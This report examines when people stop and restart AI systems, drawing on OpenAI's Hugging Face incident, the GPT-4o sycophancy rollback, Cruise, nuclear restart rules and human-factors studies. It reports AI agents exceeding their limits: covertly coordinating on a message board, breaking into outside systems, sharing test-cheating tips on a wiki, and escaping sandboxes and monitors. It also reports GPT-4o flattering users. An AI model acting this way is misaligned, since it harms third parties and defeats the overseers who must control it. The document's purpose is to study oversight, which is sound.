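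In terms of the cost rule, the scale mostly estimates *L*, the harm from a real fault, although ease and discoverability also affect how likely an attack is. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it with three systems that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it, and SSVC uses a decision tree to decide how urgently to respond. Security teams evidently found that a severity score alone didn't tell them what to do.

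Anthropic has committed to a response only for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It will begin to deploy preliminary mitigations for such a jailbreak immediately "upon confirmation of severity". A mitigation could be a new filter rather than a pause. The commitment also applies only after somebody has confirmed how serious the jailbreak is, whereas OpenAI's rule requires action when nobody can rule out the danger.

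| | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | An alert about what a model is doing | A report that somebody has got round a model's safeguards |
| What staff have to establish | That the alert is false | How severe the jailbreak is |
| Time limit | 30 minutes | None for confirming the severity |
| If they are still unsure | They should pause the activity | The proposal doesn't specify |
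| Where it applies | OpenAI's own research | Models that customers use |

OpenAI's rule is the better trigger because a responder can follow it without knowing everything. But copying it directly into a product would be expensive, since a developer that serves 5,000 businesses can't switch off its model whenever staff fail to explain an alert within half an hour. Anthropic's scale could help the developer choose a smaller step, but only if staff don't have to wait for a final score.

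A developer could combine the two. Staff would have 30 minutes to give each report a provisional level, and if they couldn't agree, they would use the highest level that the evidence didn't rule out. A medium level might mean blocking the affected kind of request, and a critical one suspending the model, until somebody showed that the level should be lower. For the model that gave dangerous advice about medicines, the developer would probably block questions about medicines that evening and leave everything else running. Competitors and pranksters could abuse this by sending alarming reports, so staff acting on unconfirmed evidence should choose steps that cause little disruption wherever possible.

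## Whether people with the authority to stop use it

OpenAI's staff had at least three warnings before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The agents kept working after the first two. After the third, staff stopped some of the work for about two days, and the break-in began four days after they let it resume.

The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability, not serving customers, so under the rule in the previous section, fairly weak evidence should have been enough to stop the test.

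### Three warnings at OpenAI

Most of the sequence below comes from OpenAI's technical report. The account of the pause in early July comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that studies whether humans could lose control of AI systems.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI mentions no stop |
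| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An outage and a new alert, then signs that somebody had taken over an internal service | Shut the service down, cancelled the agents' credentials and paused several tests |
| 7 July | Repairs were in place | Approved a restart |
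| 11–13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | Another alert, then evidence linking it to Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI hasn't identified the team that noticed the agents in May, or said whether that team could have stopped a training run. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board and didn't understand what communication between agents might mean. Responders had found a message board on 27 June, only eight days earlier, but the information seems not to have reached the people above the on-call staff.

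The advice of 27 June is the closest this record comes to a case of someone with the power to stop choosing not to. But OpenAI wrote that the on-call staff "advised" against a stop, so someone else may have had the final say. Its account of the alert gives no reason for the advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contained essentially none of the employees' reasoning. One innocent explanation is that a test of hacking ability is supposed to set off security alarms, so an engineer who traces an alarm to such a test may feel that she has dealt with it, even though she doesn't know whether the activity is staying inside the test.

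Staff may also have been under pressure to keep tests running. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees were anonymous, though the newspaper had seen messages. Even without knowing about this exchange, an engineer on call in June could have realised that stopping a test might delay a launch.

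On 5 July, staff acted quickly but treated the problem as a break-in to one service. They closed the route they had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The leaders hadn't understood that agents in separate tests were cooperating, so the repair didn't address that behaviour. Researchers then launched tests with tens of thousands of agents, and within a day some were communicating again. Casar (2026), the Democratic congressman, complained in a letter to Sam Altman that OpenAI had let evaluations continue after both the June and July alerts. That is slightly unfair about July, when OpenAI did pause several evaluations, but the pause ended before anyone in charge understood what had happened.

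Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring raised its alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the two companies found that they had been looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

Staff stopped the hacking tests in progress soon after the alert, but OpenAI did not end all training and use of the main model involved until 25 July. It shut down one more related version on 29 July.

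On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in a technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post that they "should have". It also promised to clarify who may pause the affected work, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests that staff had been unsure about this in June. The same effort produced the 30-minute rule for unexplained alerts.

### What the outside review couldn't examine

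Almost everything above about OpenAI's staff comes from OpenAI. METR's review was independent, but it was about the agents. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, the events of May, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreed period included 27 June, but nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later, so they couldn't explain why the on-call staff advised against a stop, or who approved the restart and on what grounds.

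The review had other limits, most of which METR described itself:

- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR wrote that, apart from the places it marked, nothing important to its conclusions had gone.
- The researchers had about 1,300 very long records of agents at work, far too much to read. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and these agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to catch.
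- METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 of free computing credits to do the work.
- METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and acknowledged that this had influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions.

David Krueger of the University of Montreal thought the last of these was a structural problem, because METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes him asking for dozens of properly independent investigators with as much time and access as they need. In OpenAI's favour, no American law required it to let the researchers in. It first planned a two-day visit, but it invited them back twice and gave them much more data when they said the original set was incomplete.

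A fuller review would need the on-call staff's message giving their advice, whatever they had been told about when to stop a test, and an interview with them, all of which reviewers could get without reading a million lines of agents' notes.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI has written more openly about a decision it made in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged people's anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

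Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. Its other tests looked good, and in an A/B test, a small number of users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' doubts, but launched it because of the users' reactions. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

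The reversal went much faster than at Hugging Face:

1. OpenAI released the update in stages on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April.
2. Staff watched users' reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong.
3. Late on Sunday night, they changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm.
4. On Monday 28 April, they began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because they wanted to keep the service stable.

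The rollback started about three days after the release was complete. Staff had some advantages that the June responders lacked. Users could see the flattery, the older version was ready to use, and staff could take the milder step of changing the model's instructions on Sunday while they prepared the rollback.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules, committing to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds to block a launch even when nobody can measure them well and the A/B test looks good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have been enough to block the launch. But the rule applies before release, and it doesn't let a tester block a launch herself. Somebody still has to weigh her unease against the numbers, and OpenAI, which uses "we" throughout its account, doesn't say who.

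*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the problem to too much reliance on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. OpenAI disclosed only in its second account, on 2 May, that people inside the company had sensed something wrong before launch.

### Cruise keeps its taxis running

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, developed driverless taxis and ran them on public roads. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

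Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had responded, and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the company met city, state and federal officials the next day. In those meetings, Cruise's representatives showed or tried to show a video of the accident but didn't point out the dragging. The taxis stayed on the road. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars in every other city. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars.

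Cruise's leaders had the facts on the first morning and the authority to ground the fleet, but they waited more than three weeks, and the state acted first. According to the lawyers, the leaders had an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators and were preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed Cruise for the original collision.

On 3 October, Cruise's leaders knew that a car had failed to recognise that there was a person underneath it, which seems a good enough reason to keep the cars off the road for a few days. At the time of the recall a month later, Cruise estimated that, without the repair, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drives a few million miles a year might therefore not repeat the accident for years. This gives some support for carrying on, but it was the company's own estimate and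 the leaders did not yet have it on 3 October.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to belong to whoever has the information.

Their model has a superior with formal authority and a subordinate who can suggest what to do. Each may or may not learn enough to tell a good option from a bad one. If the superior does, she decides. If only her subordinate does, she will usually approve his suggestion, provided their interests are close enough, because the alternative is to choose blindly. If her chance of being well informed is *E* and his is *e*, his real authority is (1 − *E*) × *e*.

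Suppose the retailer's head of customer operations learns enough to judge 20% of incidents, and the on-call engineer learns enough to judge 90%. The head decides 20% of the time. The engineer in effect decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, even if the rules give the decision to the head. In the other 8%, neither knows enough, and in Aghion and Tirole's model nothing happens. Aghion and Tirole treat inaction as safe because an option picked at random could be disastrous, but inaction may be dangerous when an AI system is faulty, because the system keeps running.

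The model also suggests that checking everything has a drawback. The engineer gets her way only when her boss is uninformed, so the more incidents he investigates himself, the less she gains from investigating them. If he delegates the decision, she has more reason to investigate, but he can't overrule her when their interests differ. A boss with too much to oversee gives his engineer real authority even if he doesn't intend to.

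This fits what happened at OpenAI over the summer fairly well. In June, the on-call staff had looked into the alert, and their advice decided whether to stop the hacking test, regardless of who had the formal right to stop it. In July, the leaders had the formal right to decide about the restart but lacked the information that would have made them hesitate, so a rule giving them more power would have changed nothing.

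The theory fits GPT-4o less well, because the people who decided on the launch had heard the testers' doubts. They trusted the A/B test more, which gave the people who had chosen what to measure considerable influence over the result. The theory doesn't explain Cruise at all, since its leaders had both the information and the right to act on it. Psychologists have looked for other reasons why people in that position carry on.

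### Experiments on reluctance to stop

*Escalation of commitment* is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. The classic experiment is Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play an executive funding research at a company with two divisions. Some chose which division should receive $10 million and then learned how it had done. Others were told that a predecessor had made that choice. All of them then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. In the other groups, the average for the previously chosen division was between $8 million and $9.5 million.

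Later results are mixed. In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) made seven comparisons among 365 people and found little sign of the effect. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman and colleagues (2012) pooled decades of studies and found that people responsible for the original decision were more likely to persist. Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In *Escalation at the Credit Window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks recognised bad loans more readily after senior managers had left.

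Staw's students were deciding whether to spend more, not whether to switch something off, and they had no alarm to respond to and no customers to worry about. The banks are a closer comparison for a slow decision, such as whether to withdraw a lending model that an executive championed. The evidence on quick stops is thin, and the GPT-4o case suggests the opposite pattern. OpenAI had just overridden its own testers to launch the update, but still reversed it within days.

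*Diffusion of responsibility* means that each person feels less obliged to act when others could. John Darley and Bibb Latané tested it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students sat alone in separate rooms and talked over an intercom until one of the speakers, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the voice was cut off, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person could hear and 31% of those who believed four others could. The groups were small, with 13 students each in the first and last.

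If five real bystanders had each acted independently with a probability of 31%, the chance that at least one would help would have been 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. That is almost the same as for one person who thinks she is alone, so the other four would not have made help more likely.

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer et al., 2011) combined results from more than 7,000 participants and confirmed that people help less when others are present, although the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot et al., 2020) examined security-camera recordings of 219 public arguments and fights in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine in ten cases, and this was more likely when more people were present. The findings are compatible because each person in a larger crowd can be less likely to help even though it is more likely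 that someone will.

This research probably applies best to alerts sent to a channel with fifty members, or to faults that whole departments know about. It fits the hundred people at Cruise less well, because most of them had no power to ground the cars, and those who did were discussing the accident together rather than waiting alone in separate rooms. Naming a person on the on-call rota reduces the problem, but OpenAI's most serious alerts page three teams, which could recreate the problem unless one of the people paged knows that the decision is hers.

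*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automatic aid instead of one's own checks. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer that prompted them to respond and was usually right. When it failed to prompt them about an event, they noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. When it prompted an action that the gauges showed was wrong, they took that action about 65% of the time.

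Professionals also follow wrong advice from software. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a review of studies of clinical software, found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

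An engineer whose dashboard shows only green lights is in much the same position as the students whose computer stayed silent. She may assume that nothing is wrong, and the radiologists' results suggest that experience would help her only partly. But automation bias doesn't explain what happened on 27 June, when the monitoring tool raised an alert and people decided that it didn't justify a stop, or the morning at Knight Capital, when staff didn't read the automatic messages. In both cases people gave the machine too little attention, which is probably more common where most alerts turn out to be harmless.

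None of these experiments gave a trained responder the authority to turn off a live system. They make it plausible that an engineer will hesitate to do so, but they can't show how often real responders hesitate. They also suggest some simple precautions, such as asking someone who didn't approve a launch to decide whether to reverse it.

### Stops that leave no report

Published incidents can't show that either. Companies tend to write reports when something has gone badly wrong, which usually means the stop came late. If an engineer had halted OpenAI's hacking test on the afternoon of 27 June, Hugging Face would have had nothing to disclose, no congressman would have written a letter, and the only record might have been a short entry in a shift log.

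Suppose a company has 100 incidents in a year, and its staff stop the system within an hour in 80 of them and too late in the other 20. If the company publishes four of the quick stops and 18 of the late ones, outsiders will conclude that staff stop too late more than 80% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. These numbers are invented, but nobody outside the companies has the real ones.

It is hard to judge the people on call in June because OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts they received that month, or how many they looked into and rightly left alone. The advice of 27 June was an ordinary judgement that turned out badly if they had cleared 200 similar alerts from hacking tests without any harm, but it is much harder to defend if this was the only alert of its kind.

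Late stops can also go unreported. Nolan reports that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a little-visited German wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests. Outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. The edits stopped abruptly after addresses linked to OpenAI visited the site, and the researchers inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. If so, somebody at OpenAI used their authority to stop the agents, but the company said nothing publicly until Reuters reported it in September. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

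The law does little to fill the gap. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover events like these. The EU's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki. But this duty depends on serious harm, so developers won't have to report most of the stops that prevented it.

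Companies also have reasons to advertise a fast response, as OpenAI did after a model reached the internet in September. The public therefore hears about both disasters too large to hide and successes a company is proud of, and least about the routine decisions in between.

Employees could describe those decisions, but they may not feel free to. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers said the company had punished them for speaking out or working with outsiders, and that their former colleagues were now more afraid to talk. OpenAI denied this and said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information. Whichever account is right, colleagues considering whether to question a decision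 to keep a test running have probably heard about the case.

Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's new outside evaluators, may find unreported stops in the intervention records it will see. But according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so. A count of alerts, stops and refusals to stop, with the time each decision took, would reveal few secrets and be more useful than another long account of a single disaster.

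## When stopping does more harm than continuing, and who may restart

An engineer may be right to hesitate before stopping a system. Suppose a hospital's software for spotting dangerous drug combinations starts giving some false warnings. If the hospital switches it off, the wards also lose the correct warnings, and a patient may suffer harm that the software would have prevented. Critics of kill switches think governments and companies give too little attention to cases like this.

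### The sceptics' case

Some sceptics doubt that one switch can stop very much. Law professor Thinh Nguyen pointed out that an agent can change to another company's model, and A-Team Insight noted that a service can move its traffic abroad. Suppose criminals run an agent that can use any of five developers' models. If the government orders one developer to shut off its model, the agent is interrupted only until its program tries the next model, while all of that developer's lawful customers lose access until the government lifts the order.

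This is a strong argument against relying on a single switch for AI in general. It applies much less to the retailer's engineer, who can stop one agent from issuing refunds by removing its login, whichever model it uses. Even against the criminals, an order helps if only one of the five models is good enough for their attack. That is partly why Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether weaker models could do what Claude Fable 5 did.

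Other sceptics worry about the people who depend on a system that works. Gary Barlet of Illumio warned that using an off switch too aggressively could cause economic harm. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", a figure that presumably counts everyone who could have used it. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the harm to bystanders is real. The best reply is that many stops are broad only because nobody has built a narrower one. Anthropic cut off its American users in June, though nobody wanted that, because it couldn't check anybody's nationality.

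In *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, Popovski, who advises the Governance Institute of Australia on policy, argues that a "big red button" mentality undermines accountability. He wants organisations to put their effort into preventing agents from misbehaving, and to give each agent only the access its task requires. He says boards and executives should approve a statement of what each agent may decide, when it must refer a decision upwards, and which decisions they reserve for people. In his view, organisations shouldn't leave these choices to the developer.

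A company could easily neglect prevention because it has a switch, though Popovski gives no example of one that did. If the head of customer operations knows that an engineer can stop refunds within a minute, he may let the agent approve refunds of £2,000 instead of £200. A fault that nobody notices for five minutes could then cost ten times as much.

But prevention also fails. OpenAI spent weeks strengthening its research environments after the attack on Hugging Face, but Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades were insufficient. Without a way to stop the model, OpenAI could only have watched it. Popovski accepts a kill switch as a last resort and includes a mandatory fail-safe for high-risk systems in his list of controls, so he disagrees with the switch's supporters mainly about priorities.

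### How dependence makes a stop more expensive

Stopping an AI system usually does the least harm soon after an organisation adopts it, while the people who used to do the work are still there. Suppose the bank with the lending model receives 500 applications a month, or about 25 each working day. Before it bought the model, five loan officers each handled five applications a day. If the bank stops the model in the first month, those officers can take over. Two years later, four of them have left, so a stop of ten working days would leave 200 of the 250 new applicants without an answer.

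When the fallback gets worse, the responder needs stronger evidence to justify a stop. At the payments company, a stop cost $50,000 an hour and a real fault $2 million, so a 2.5% chance of a fault was enough. If the company dismisses the staff who could approve transfers by hand, and a stop then costs $400,000 an hour, the threshold rises to 20%. An alert with a 10% chance of being true no longer justifies a full stop, although the fault is as dangerous as before. Growth alone doesn't necessarily raise the threshold. A company that handles twice as many transfers loses roughly twice as much from both a stop and fraud, so the threshold stays about the same.

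Skills can decline even when the staff stay. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, compared with 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. But these were experienced doctors, and three months is a short time to lose a skill.

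Some skills last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, although many rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that the automation normally handled, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. Similarly, the retailer's clerks might remember how to issue a refund but no longer be good at recognising a suspicious request.

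An organisation may not discover that its staff can no longer do the work themselves until it stops the system. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2018) describes an accounting firm that gave up software for managing fixed assets. Accountants who had relied on it for years found that they had lost knowledge they needed to do the work.

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on what happens when computer systems stop, though it isn't specific to AI. *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen et al., 2018) searched about 80,000 reports of safety problems and found 76 that staff had explicitly linked to an outage of the records system. In 46% of these, the hospital had no downtime procedure or staff didn't follow it. Only 28% indicated that staff had carried out the procedure successfully. Staff have little reason to file a report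 when an outage goes smoothly, so these figures probably make hospitals look worse prepared than they are.

Patients may die when a hospital loses most of its systems at once, as can happen in a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that deaths among Medicare patients who were already in hospital when an attack began rose from roughly three in 100 to four in 100. Withdrawing one model, such as the one behind Michigan's sepsis alerts, should do far less damage.

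The bank could slow the decline by permanently sending one application in ten to a loan officer. That is 50 a month, or about half of one officer's time. This would keep at least one person in practice and give the bank human decisions to compare with the model's. A long stop would require more people, so the bank would also need an arrangement to borrow or hire them.

### What Fable 5's customers lost

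Anthropic's customers had no time to prepare for the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. On the day Anthropic received the order, it announced that it had to "abruptly disable" the model for everyone. It said it was trying to restore access as soon as possible but couldn't give a date, so customers didn't know whether to wait or start moving their work elsewhere.

Anthropic's other models stayed available. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so most customers could presumably go back to the model they had used the week before. Few firms would have had time to dismiss staff or rebuild their software around Fable 5. The law firm Steptoe saw the episode as a preview of what could happen to a team that had standardised on one model and lost it indefinitely, and advised firms not to let anything critical depend on a single tool.

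Some of the people who lost access were defending computer networks. Steptoe quotes an open letter in which security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, said the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. The partners who used Claude Mythos 5 for defensive work may have lost the most, because Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some American organisations waited two weeks to get it back, and other partners waited longer.

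Fable 5 came back on 1 July, but customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. The new filter also interrupted harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, customers on most subscription plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and after that they needed usage credits.

Anthropic did not estimate in either of its statements how much the suspension harmed its customers, so it is hard to compare that harm with the danger from the jailbreak. If the jailbreak was as minor as the company claimed, the order probably did more harm than good. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement with the administration as a "fragile truce", which gives customers another reason to keep a second model ready.

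### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Users can also press a company to restore a withdrawn model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from the menu without a transition period. Many users objected immediately. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, while others missed its warmth and described the change as losing a friend. A fault in the system that chose between versions of GPT-5 also made the new model seem less capable on its first day.

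Within a day Sam Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it was back in their menus within a week. He wrote on X that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on for work had been a mistake, and he promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again. Free users, the large majority, didn't get the model back.

The removal affected safety, though OpenAI hadn't presented it as a safety measure. GPT-4o's flattery had led to the rollback in April. In OpenAI's own tests, with prompts designed to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5. The complaints showed that people relied on GPT-4o, but they weren't evidence that it was good for them. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven lawsuits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If these allegations are right,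 some of the distress at losing the model came from the same attachment that made it harmful.

A company in this position has to take users' distress seriously without treating it as evidence about whether the model is safe. OpenAI could have given notice, kept the old model for people whose work depended on it, and offered help to those who had become attached to it. It might then have avoided the choice between withdrawing the model suddenly and restoring it for everyone who paid.

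OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It gave about two weeks' notice, which may not count as "plenty", and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that share applied to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, it would be about 800,000 people. The percentage understates demand because free users couldn't choose the model. People protested again, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision.

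### What a restart should require

A stopped system causes no new harm and sets off no alerts, so a weekend without incidents after a stop isn't evidence that the fault is gone. Somebody has to find the cause, test a repair, or run the system again on a small scale.

A small restart can provide useful evidence at low cost. Suppose the payments company stopped its system because there was a 10% chance of a real fault, and now lets it approve 5% of transfers for an hour. A real fault would allow $100,000 of fraud in that time, so the expected fraud is $10,000. If the hour would reveal a real fault nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to about 1.1% (0.01 divided by 0.91), below the 2.5% threshold for stopping. But thieves who notice the change might wait until the full service returns, which would make a clean result weaker evidence.

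OpenAI restarted its research in parts after July 2026. On 20 July, it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI later noted that its pause in training hadn't halted all research. The restart went roughly as follows:

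1. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to run code.
2. It then examined each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first.
3. It gave priority to safety and alignment work when moving Astra's workloads to the more secure environments. On 18 August, many of Astra's workloads were still paused.
4. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run but continued to hold back some smaller experiments, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

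This approach limits the damage if one of the decisions is wrong. It also allows for some work being more urgent, since a long pause in safety research has its own dangers. However, the label "safety work" is a poor guide to what is safe to run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability, which a company might well class as safety work.

OpenAI described the requirements for a restart, such as stronger isolation from the internet, but did not say who decided that a workload had met them. Just over three weeks after the large run restarted, a model in training reached the live internet, and OpenAI stopped again.

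OpenAI looked harder for weaknesses before the second restart by setting teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its services. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's conclusion that its agents had found no easy way to get online without the monitors noticing. There could still be a difficult route, or one that the monitors would notice. In the second case, somebody would still have to stop the agent in time.

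Trying to defeat a repair gives much better evidence that it works than installing it does. But OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and stood to gain from resuming. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified the fixes by 22 October.

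### How nuclear plants restart

American nuclear plants must meet a stricter standard, set by a federal rule reproduced in eCFR. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit on an important measurement such as pressure, the operator must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and record the cause and the reasons for the repair. The operator can't restart the reactor until the NRC authorises it.

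The NRC also tightened the rules for less serious shutdowns after two failures at the Salem plant in New Jersey. On 22 February 1983, an automatic shutdown failed, but an operator shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment, so nobody noticed the failure and the plant restarted. Investigators discovered it only after the automatic shutdown failed again three days later.

In *Generic Letter 83-28*, the NRC told plants to have procedures for making sure they fully understood the cause of an unscheduled shutdown before restarting. It also expected the procedures to include the criteria for an acceptable restart, the responsibilities and authority of the people involved, and the criteria for bringing in an independent reviewer.

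OpenAI's restart on 7 July resembles the first restart at Salem, because the leaders involved hadn't understood that agents in separate tests were cooperating. A rule like the NRC's would have required them to explain, before launching more tests, how somebody had taken over an internal service. Their explanation might still have been wrong, but it would have had to be in writing, and a colleague who knew about the message board could have challenged it.

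Applying the whole nuclear standard to every AI system would be excessive. Nobody fully understands why a large model gives a particular answer, so a developer that had to explain every fault completely might never restart its system. The retailer can turn its refund agent back on once it has found the corrupted table of card numbers and checked a few hundred refunds. An outside regulator makes more sense for a system that could attack other companies, because those companies would suffer much of the harm from a mistaken restart.

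Even an experienced regulator can have vague standards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the NRC let plants restart after shutdowns over safety or management problems. According to the full title of GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), the NRC's actions "appear reasonable" but it needed criteria. An AI regulator with the same power and no criteria could keep a product off the market for as long as it liked, or give in to a company's complaints.

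### Whether the person who stopped the system must agree

The engineer who stopped the refund agent knows what worried her, and a manager who restarts it without asking her may repeat the fault. If he can overrule her within minutes, her authority to stop the agent has little effect. But she may be asleep or on holiday when the repair is ready, and she may not know about the contracts that the stop is putting at risk. She could also be too cautious, since people may blame her if the fault returns but not if customers wait another day.

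Existing arrangements differ on this.

| What stopped | Who may restart it | Does whoever stopped it have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| A job under the stop-work policy that SHRM describes | A designated person | No, but a worker who still objects can move to another job |
| A ChatGPT or Codex task that OpenAI's monitor has paused | The user may be asked to review the action first | No |
| Fable 5, after the export order | Anthropic, once the government had lifted the order | Yes |
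| A reactor that exceeded a safety limit | The operator, once the NRC has authorised it | The operator makes the stop but can't restart on its own decision |

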